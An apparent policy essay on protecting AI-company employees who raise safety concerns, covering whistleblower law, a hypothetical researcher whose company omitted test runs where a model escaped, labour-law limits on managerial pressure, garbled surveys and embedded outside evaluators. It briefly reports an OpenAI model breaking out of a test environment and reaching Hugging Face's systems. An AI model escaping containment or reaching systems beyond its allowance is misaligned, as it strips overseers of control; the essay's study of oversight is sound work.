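SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. An engineer who trains models and discovers a problem may not be covered. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, worked on training.

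New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section of its own, but employees in New York can use the state's general labour law, which covers reports of lawbreaking and of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois has had similar wording in its general whistleblower law since 2025. The state's new frontier AI law adds independent audits from 2028, which would give a worried researcher someone outside management who is already entitled to examine the evidence.

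The European Union's whistleblower directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also report directly to the authorities. The directive covers breaches of listed EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025 that accepts anonymous messages. The directive is less useful to Google DeepMind's staff in London, or to anyone in San Francisco, because it relies on the courts of EU member states to protect people from retaliation.

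American federal law has no equivalent. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect anyone at an AI company who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and could report it internally or to the government. A contract signed in advance could not force them into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended it to contractors.

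Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in July and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether federal law would have protected her. She would have had a better case under the proposed act, which does not require 50 likely victims.

The act was still a proposal in mid-September. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled and that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. A letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that supported regulation, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but listed whistleblower protection among other measures worth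 considering, not among its minimum demands. Encode AI, which had supported *Pacing the Frontier*, signed the letter.

### One researcher's options

A hypothetical researcher in California tests whether AI models can escape from a closed environment. Her company publishes a risk report that calls the danger low because none of 200 short test runs ended in an escape. The chief executive praises the report in public. The researcher knows that the report omits 20 longer runs, three of which ended in an escape. The authors may have had a good reason to leave them out, such as a faulty setup, but she wants someone to check.

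Her manager is the quickest route and could get the report corrected within days. She can quote the chief executive's warnings about AI, and if she has often helped her manager, her challenge may seem less hostile. But if the manager worked on the report, he would be judging a complaint about his own work. She should put the complaint in writing, because at Boeing concerns that reached managers did not reliably go any further. A good outcome requires somebody who did not write the report to look at the 20 runs and tell her what they found, even if the company doesn't agree with her.

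The anonymous channel protects her less than she might expect. If only four people had access to the longer runs, anyone who reads her message can tell that one of those four wrote it. She could leave out the details, but then the investigator would have little to investigate. Whoever receives the message also needs to understand the tests. A compliance officer who doesn't will probably ask the people who wrote the report to explain, and may accept their explanation.

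SB 53 very likely covers her because she assesses risk for a living. The company then owes her a monthly update, and her report should reach the directors within a quarter. If she alleges wrongdoing by the chief executive, the company need not share her report with him. If she says only that the document he praised is mistaken, he will probably see her report along with the rest of the leadership. A researcher who avoids accusing anyone is therefore less protected from the executive she contradicts.

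Outside the company, she can go to California's attorney general. She could report that the model poses a catastrophic danger, but she would have to argue that an escape could plausibly kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. It would be easier to report a violation of SB 53, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Leaving out the only runs in which the model escaped might count as misleading. The company could answer that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. She doesn't have to win that argument to be protected, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported.

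A colleague who trains models and saw the same runs is in a weaker position, since SB 53's protections probably don't cover him. He could use California's older law, which protects any employee who reports a violation, but he would have to claim that the omission was illegal, not just that the model was dangerous.

The AI Office in Brussels would accept her report anonymously and can demand documents from the company, but she would again risk retaliation. She could rely on the directive if she worked in the company's Dublin office, but it would not get her job back in California. In New York or Illinois, she could rely on the general state laws without having to predict a catastrophe.

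She has no obvious federal agency to call. If her company is listed, she could tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company misled investors, which brings established protections and sometimes a financial reward. Anthropic's staff have had this route since November. But she would have to describe what she sees as a danger to the public as a loss to shareholders. Under Grassley's bill, she could report it as a danger to the public.

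That leaves the press or an open letter, where she would have the least protection. SB 53 covers reports to the authorities and inside the company, but not to journalists. European law protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. In California, she would be relying on her employer's reluctance to be seen punishing a safety researcher. That reluctance is probably stronger at a company whose chief executive has just endorsed his staff's warnings, but she would have to break a confidentiality agreement before knowing whether it would protect her.

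## Rules and designs that keep staff expression independent

Americans have been trying since the nineteenth century to stop employers from controlling how their workers vote, whether they join unions and which politicians they give money to. Organisers of open letters about AI could borrow several of the resulting safeguards.

### The secret ballot

In 1880, an overseer named Staples followed his road-building crew to the polls in Portland, Maine, shouting at them to "vote for your bread and butter". He stood in the room and watched each man choose a ballot, fold it and put it in the box. They all voted as he wished, though a bricklayer whispered to the poll workers that he would have picked a different ballot if he could.

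In *Mind How You Vote, Boys*, Cohn-Postar (2020) argues that between 1873 and 1896, American employers threatened on a mass scale to fire men who voted the wrong way. The threats worked because each party had its own ballot, so anyone watching could see which one a voter took. Between 1888 and 1892, nearly every state outside the Deep South passed a ballot secrecy law, partly to stop this. Employers could still make the threat, but they could no longer see how each man voted.

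Secret-ballot laws seem to have helped. In the 1896 presidential election, many large employers thought the Democratic candidate, William Jennings Bryan, threatened their prosperity. They could no longer watch their employees vote, so they pressured them over what they said about politics, which Cohn-Postar considers less effective. Ten years later, a powerful man in Kansas City telephoned a probation officer, Frank McCrary, and told him to pledge his vote if he wanted to keep his job. McCrary publicly threatened to resign unless city employees could vote freely, and his boss supported him. But by then elections were also less competitive, the economy was steadier and the press had made intimidation embarrassing, so it is unclear from this history how much secrecy achieved by itself.

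Signing an open letter is political speech, which the secret ballot doesn't protect from pressure. Ballot secrecy is also compulsory, so voters can't prove how they voted and a boss gains little by asking. Anonymity was optional on *Pacing the Frontier*, so an employee could still sign by name to please a manager. Compulsory anonymity would prevent that, but readers trust a letter partly because researchers they have heard of signed it by name.

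### What managers may ask under labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who organise over their working conditions. Section 8(a)(2) forbids employers to dominate a labour organisation, interfere in running it or support it with money. Congress had company unions in mind, which employers set up to keep workers from forming their own. The Supreme Court held in 1939 that such a body was unlawful even if the workers were happy with it.

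A company union resembles the worst kind of endorsed staff letter, one that management writes but that appears to come from employees. However, the ban on company unions covers only organisations that deal with the employer over matters such as pay, grievances and working conditions, so it does not cover a letter to the government about AI. It might cover a permanent staff safety committee if management chose the members and discussed working conditions with them.

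The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, also limits how far employers may help with staff petitions. When employees want to remove their union, a manager may tell them where to file a petition if they ask. He may not start the petition or go around asking people to sign. Three of the board's decisions deal with similar requests:

- **Struksnes Construction (1967)** concerned an employer that polled its workers about a union. The board held that such a poll is normally unlawful unless the employer is checking a union's claim to have majority support, tells employees so, promises no reprisals and uses a secret ballot. The employer must also not have created a coercive atmosphere in other ways.
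- **Allegheny Ludlum (2001)** concerned a steel company that filmed employees for a video against a union. An employer may invite everyone to appear through a general announcement that explains the purpose and promises neither punishment nor reward. Employees must be able to decide without a supervisor present.
- **Harborside Healthcare (2004)** concerned a supervisor at a nursing home who urged staff to support a union. The board held that when supervisors ask employees to sign union cards, the request tends to interfere with free choice unless something offsets it. To decide whether to overturn an election, it also considers whether the conduct could have changed the result.

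The Allegheny Ludlum decision rests on the idea that a request can work as a poll. If a research lead messages each of her six team members to ask whether they would like to sign, she will know within a day who is willing. She would not learn this from a notice sent to the whole company.

In Harborside, the pressure came from a supervisor who disagreed with her employer. A team lead at Meta could similarly have pressed her staff to sign the July statement, even though Mark Zuckerberg disliked its message. Organisers who watch only for pressure from the chief executive would miss pressure from supervisors.

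Whether someone is a supervisor under the act depends on her authority, not her title. A supervisor can use her own judgment to hire, fire, promote, reward, discipline or direct others, or to effectively recommend such steps. An employer that says someone is a supervisor has to prove it. In March, the NLRB (2026) found that a shipping company had failed to prove this for its chief mates, and in July the NLRB (2026) let stand a finding that a "Senior Finance Program Manager" was not a supervisor. A research lead whose reviews settle her team's raises probably is a supervisor, in which case the act would not protect her own organising.

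Struksnes, Allegheny Ludlum and Harborside are probably still good law, although the board has begun reversing precedents. The Senate gave Republicans a 3–1 majority on 7 August, and by tradition the board needs three votes to overrule a precedent, according to Taft's *A New NLRB Majority*. Benesch's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* (2026) lists the decisions that the general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants reversed. The three decisions are on neither law firm's list. The new majority's first reversal removed tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

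Carey also wants to overrule McLaren Macomb, a 2023 decision that bars employers from offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used non-disparagement terms in the past, so that case matters more to AI staff than most of the others.

### The employer's right to speak

Congress amended the act in 1947 to protect employers who express their views on unions without threats or promises. But in 2024 the board held that employers may not force staff to attend meetings where they express those views. Carey has asked the board to reverse that decision too.

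California tried to go further with SB 399, which would have stopped employers from punishing staff who skip meetings about the employer's political or religious opinions, including opinions on pending legislation (Barnes & Thornburg). Bruenig (2026) reports in *10/30/2026* that a federal appeals court kept the law blocked in October because it probably violates the First Amendment. The court treated SB 399 as a restriction on speech because whether an employer had broken the law would depend on what was said at the meeting. It was not persuaded that employees are a "captive audience" who need protection from such speech.

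The chief executive of a San Francisco AI company may therefore hold an all-hands meeting to argue for a staff petition, and California cannot currently use SB 399 to protect an engineer who doesn't attend. An older California law forbids employers from using the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activity. American law thus restricts coercion much more than encouragement, and most of the protection against encouragement would have to come from rules that companies or organisers adopt voluntarily.

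### Asking staff for political donations

Federal election rules are a useful model because they are written for companies that have already taken a side. Many American corporations run a political fund, called a "separate segregated fund" in the regulations, and ask employees to give to it.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Separate segregated funds*, anyone who asks an employee to donate to a company's fund must explain the fund's political purpose and the employee's right to refuse without reprisal. The company may suggest an amount only if it also says that employees may give more, less or nothing, and that it will not favour or disadvantage anyone for their choice. The fund may not use money obtained by threatening someone's job.

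Employees who are neither managers nor shareholders get more protection. The company may ask them for contributions to its political fund only twice a year, by letter to their homes, and may not collect the money through payroll. The FEC's *Twice-yearly solicitations of expanded class* explains that replies go to a custodian, such as a bank. The custodian gives the fund the names of people who make a single gift above $50 or give more than $200 in a year. Otherwise it may reveal only the total number of contributions, so the company cannot tell a small donor from someone who gave nothing.

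Suppose a company writes to 1,000 employees, and 10 give $500 each while 30 give $40 each. The company learns the names of the ten larger donors and the total number of donors, which is 40. It can't tell which of the other 990 employees gave, but 960 of them gave nothing, so a manager who assumed that any one of them had refused would be right 97 percent of the time. The custodian effectively conceals who refused only if many people make small donations.

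Optional anonymity on *Pacing the Frontier* had the same weakness. On the first day, 405 of Anthropic's roughly 5,567 employees signed by name and 128 signed anonymously. If a manager could not find an employee's name, there was only about a 2.5 percent chance that the employee had signed anonymously. Non-signers at Anthropic were safe mainly because there were so many of them, unlike the few non-signers at OpenAI in 2023.

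The donation rules also let a company ask its executives and shareholders for money at any time, without a custodian. At an AI company, an engineer who owns vested shares would probably count as a shareholder, so the employees with the largest financial stakes would get the least protection. Enforcement is uncertain too, as the commissioners' deadlock over Murray Energy showed.

A stricter rule covers workplace plans in which employees control their own political money. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) forbids the bank or trustee to tell the company who gave money or who received it. The Code of Federal Regulations also lets federal employees recruit volunteers for a political campaign, but not their own subordinates. In federal workplace charity drives, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preventing coercive activity* prohibits even the appearance that employees lack a free choice about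 whether to give and whether to publicise their gift. A letter's organisers could apply the same standard to signing and to being named.

### Recording some complaints at random

A custodian protects employees only as long as nobody leaks the names. Another approach is to make each person's record unreliable while keeping the records accurate for the group as a whole.

Suppose an outside research group asks 1,000 employees, "Has a manager pressed you to sign the letter?" Sixty people have been pressed and would say so if they felt safe. Before the survey starts, the software picks 200 employees at random and records their answers as "yes" whatever they say. Everyone knows this, but nobody knows whom it has picked.

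Of the 940 people who answer "no", the software will on average have picked a fifth, or 188. The survey therefore records 60 + 188 = 248 yeses, or 24.8 percent. The researchers can recover the true rate because they know how often the software intervened:

(recorded share − random share) / (1 − random share) = (0.248 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.06

This gives 6 percent, the correct answer. A manager who got hold of the file would find 248 people who appeared to have complained, but only 24 percent of them really had.

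In the hard garbling that Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, a fifth of the people who say "no" show up as complainers anyway. This protects people who complain in two ways. The manager can't be confident that a recorded complaint is real, so he has less reason to punish anyone for it. Keeping quiet also no longer guarantees safety, so an honest employee has less to lose by speaking.

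The idea builds on a theory by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel about managers who threaten informants. If a company investigates only after a complaint, a manager who is investigated knows that somebody complained. He can threaten to punish anyone who complains, and if everyone believes him, nobody complains and he never has to carry out the threat. If the company sometimes investigates without a complaint, an investigation is weaker evidence that somebody complained.

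In a list experiment, respondents control their own answers. A frightened employee can give the lowest plausible number, and a manager can tell the whole team to do the same. Once everyone else gives the safe answer, an employee who gives a risky one can no longer plausibly deny it. Software that changes the answers itself avoids this problem, though employees have to trust that it works as described.

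Boudreau and colleagues tested the method at two plants of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. In the garbled version, the interviewer explained that the system would record at least one answer in five as a yes, and promised workers who said yes that "you won't be the only one".

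| Harassment by a supervisor | Asked directly | With garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% |

In the main comparison, garbling increased reports of threats by 45 percent, physical harassment by 290 percent and sexual harassment by 271 percent. These figures are based on estimates of how many workers meant to say yes, after removing the yes answers added at random. Chatting with workers to build trust had no clear overall effect, and neither did leaving out questions about their team and supervisor.

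The workers had less than seven years of schooling on average, so confusion could have produced some of the extra reports. But about nine in ten answered both comprehension questions correctly, and the increase remained when the researchers counted everyone who had made a mistake as a "no". Both groups then answered another sensitive question without garbling, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Their answers were similar, which suggests that the garbling, rather than the interviewer's reassuring words, caused the increase.

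However, nobody checked the reports against what had happened. Boudreau and colleagues assumed that workers did not invent harassment, which is reasonable where reporting it carries a stigma. But an engineer who wanted to discredit a letter she disliked could more easily invent pressure from a manager. The experiment was also a single survey by outsiders, so it could not show whether workers would keep trusting the system after the company acted on the results.

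The method is fairly precise if the software fixes the number of random yeses in advance. In the example with 1,000 employees, the estimate of 6 percent would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. If the software instead randomized each person separately, the margin would be about 3 points, still far better than the 12 points of a list experiment of the same size. But fixing the number protects people less if the answers leak. A manager who knew that exactly two of his ten team members had random yeses, and saw three yeses, would know that at least one was real.

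The main drawback of garbling is that nobody can safely act against a manager because of a single recorded complaint. Garbling suits questions about how common something is, but a researcher who wants a particular test investigated still needs another route. The experiment also suggests that companies should not wait for a second complaint before looking into the first, because in teams where someone reported sexual harassment, the estimated chance that a second person did so was only 8 percent.

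Organisers must also decide which answer needs protection. At a company whose leaders have endorsed a warning about AI, the awkward answer may be "I'm not worried". The software should then record some answers at random as "not worried", because recording them as "worried" would protect people who already agree with management.

### Official dissent and outside evaluators

Some employees want to disagree with a policy openly without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The US State Department created its Dissent Channel for this purpose in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send the department's leaders a message opposing a policy. Under the rules, they are entitled to a substantive reply and protection from reprisals.

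In July 2021, about two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. Their message reached the secretary of state about a month before the city fell. In 2017, roughly 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent memo against President Trump's travel ban. Despite a promise against reprisals, the White House spokesman responded that they should "get with the program" or go. Staff can evidently use the channel to get an unwelcome warning to the secretary of state, but these cases do not show that doing so changes policy.

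An AI company could copy the duty to reply. A researcher who thought its risk report was too optimistic would send her reasons to the company's leaders, who would have to answer in writing within, say, 30 days. This would take senior people's time, and the memos would sometimes leak. The company would have to accept both if it wanted to hear disagreement before it appeared in a resignation letter.

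Outside evaluators can reduce the need for employees to speak publicly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Dario Amodei promised them permanent access to Anthropic in an essay last September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would have access comparable to an employee's, follow decisions about how models are built and released, talk directly to staff and report incidents.

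Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to serve as an independent evaluator. The company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). An evaluator with a large contract has reason to avoid upsetting its client, much as an employee has reason to avoid upsetting her manager.

A second arrangement avoids that problem. In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR has six people there and can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the work and accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*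 (2026). Anthropic can still ask METR to remove certain kinds of information from its reports.

An employee can tell an evaluator such as METR that a report left out some test runs, and the evaluator can examine them. If METR publishes its findings, readers don't need to guess the employee's motives or even know that an employee raised the issue. IT之家 reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on risk. This encouragement helps an internal critic more than another endorsement of a joint statement would, because it invites challenging voice as well as supportive voice.

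The arrangement is too new for anyone to know how well it works. METR depends on Anthropic for its access, and colleagues may notice who visits the evaluators' desks. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. IT之家 reported that Altman had praised the proposal but that OpenAI had announced no similar plan by mid-October.

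### A procedure for the next staff letter

If employees at several AI companies write another letter about AI risk and want readers to know that it represents their own views, they could combine these safeguards into a two-week procedure. Nobody has tried the whole combination, so its effects are uncertain.

An outside custodian, such as a university or a law firm, would collect the signatures. It would verify each signer's employer without using company email, which the employer may be able to read. It would publish nothing until signing closed, then release the total for each company and the names of signers who had agreed to be named. It would never give the companies the other names. Proper checks take money and time. The list would also attract hackers, and a court might order the custodian to hand it over.

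Without a public list, employees can't see who has signed, so nobody signs merely because a chief scientist did. But frightened employees also can't see that others agree with them, and the Pittsburgh experiment on attitudes to immigration suggests that seeing such agreement can free people to act. The custodian could partly solve this by promising to release a company's signatures only if at least 50 of its employees sign. A worried engineer would then know she could not end up alone on the list. If only 40 signed, though, the public would never see their signatures.

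Executives would sign a separate list, which the custodian would publish at the same time as the staff list. In the theory of informational cascades, a group may do better when its best-informed members choose last, and this design would come close to that. The test for who counts as an executive should be authority over other people's pay and careers, as in labour law, because job titles vary so much at AI companies. While people are deciding whether to sign, the letter would lose some of the publicity that famous names bring. The staff total would also leave out some of the best-informed researchers, since many of them run teams.

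One rule would let managers sign a letter but bar them from asking the people who report to them to sign, or whether they had signed. The organisers would announce the letter to everyone at once and promise that nobody would gain or lose by their decision. The rule would prevent some useful conversations, because a team lead often knows more about the subject than anyone else her staff talk to. It would also be hard to enforce in private chats. A garbled survey, which randomly changes some answers to protect respondents, could at least estimate how many people a manager had pressed to sign.

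The companies would say nothing for or against the letter until signing closed. In July, most people had signed before Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, but the list stayed open afterwards, so readers of the final count could not tell earlier signatures from later ones without old copies of the page. A closing date would fix that, but waiting for it would be harmful in an emergency, when two weeks might matter, and it would shut out employees who were on holiday or needed longer to think.

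The organisers would also publish an account of who was asked. It would state how many people at each company were invited, when and through which channels, who wrote the text, and whether any manager or communications employee had seen a draft. Five hundred signatures mean something very different if the organisers invited 600 people than if they invited 5,500. With such an account, readers would not have had to argue over whether OpenAI or only some of its researchers had helped to shape the July text. Publishing it would sometimes embarrass the organisers, because a low response looks bad and they might have to reveal that they had mostly invited their friends.

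Finally, an outside polling organisation would survey all staff anonymously while signing was open. It would ask how worried they were about the danger described in the letter and whether they had signed, which would give the signing rates for worried and unworried staff.

For example, suppose 700 of a company's 1,000 employees reply. If 63 of the 210 who are worried have signed (30 percent), and 49 of the 490 who are not (10 percent), a signature from this company has a likelihood ratio of 3. The custodian's count provides a check on the survey. If the custodian has 160 signatures, 16 percent of all staff signed, which matches the 112 out of 700 in the survey. If 30 percent of respondents had instead said they had signed, the polling organisation would know that signers had been more likely to reply or that some people had not told the truth.

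The survey would not show whether worried employees had formed their own view or adopted their chief executive's. It might also undermine the letter if it showed that only a small minority of staff were worried, so organisers and companies would have to agree in advance to publish the results whatever they were. The pollster would need each company's help to reach everyone, and should not publish separate figures for small teams, where colleagues could guess who had said what.

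The survey and the closing date would probably help readers most, because the survey shows how many staff agree and the closing date removes the effect of a later endorsement. Small groups of employees with no budget could still set a closing date, adopt the rule for managers and report who was asked.

### When management says nothing

Silence from management can also influence staff. If a company often comments on AI policy but ignores a letter from its employees, the employees may reasonably conclude that their leaders dislike the letter.

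Suppose employees think management is equally likely to like or dislike a letter. Management endorses half the letters it likes and says nothing about the rest. When it is silent, the chance that it dislikes the letter rises from 50 to 67 percent. If management had promised to stay silent about every staff letter until signing closed, the chance would remain at 50 percent. The company therefore has to adopt this rule before it knows what the next letter will say, and keep to it when the letter criticises the company.

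A consistent rule cannot make staff forget what their leaders have already said, such as Anthropic's call in June for a way to pause AI development. The rule would help more when the subject is new, or when management has not yet taken a position on a specific demand.

A leader's silence may also deprive employees of information. Staff would make a better decision if they knew about any alarming test results their chief executive had seen. Management could give all employees the results before the statement opened for signing, without recommending what to do. Employees could then judge the evidence themselves instead of guessing it from their leader's signature. Wider access would increase the risk of leaks, and everyone would still depend on the same tests.

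Some leaders will refuse to stay silent because they think the danger is too urgent or the letter is harmful. They are entitled to speak, and the ruling on SB 399 suggests that lawmakers would have trouble stopping them. Organisers can still ask each company to accept the rules beforehand, and can print its answer next to its employees' signatures.
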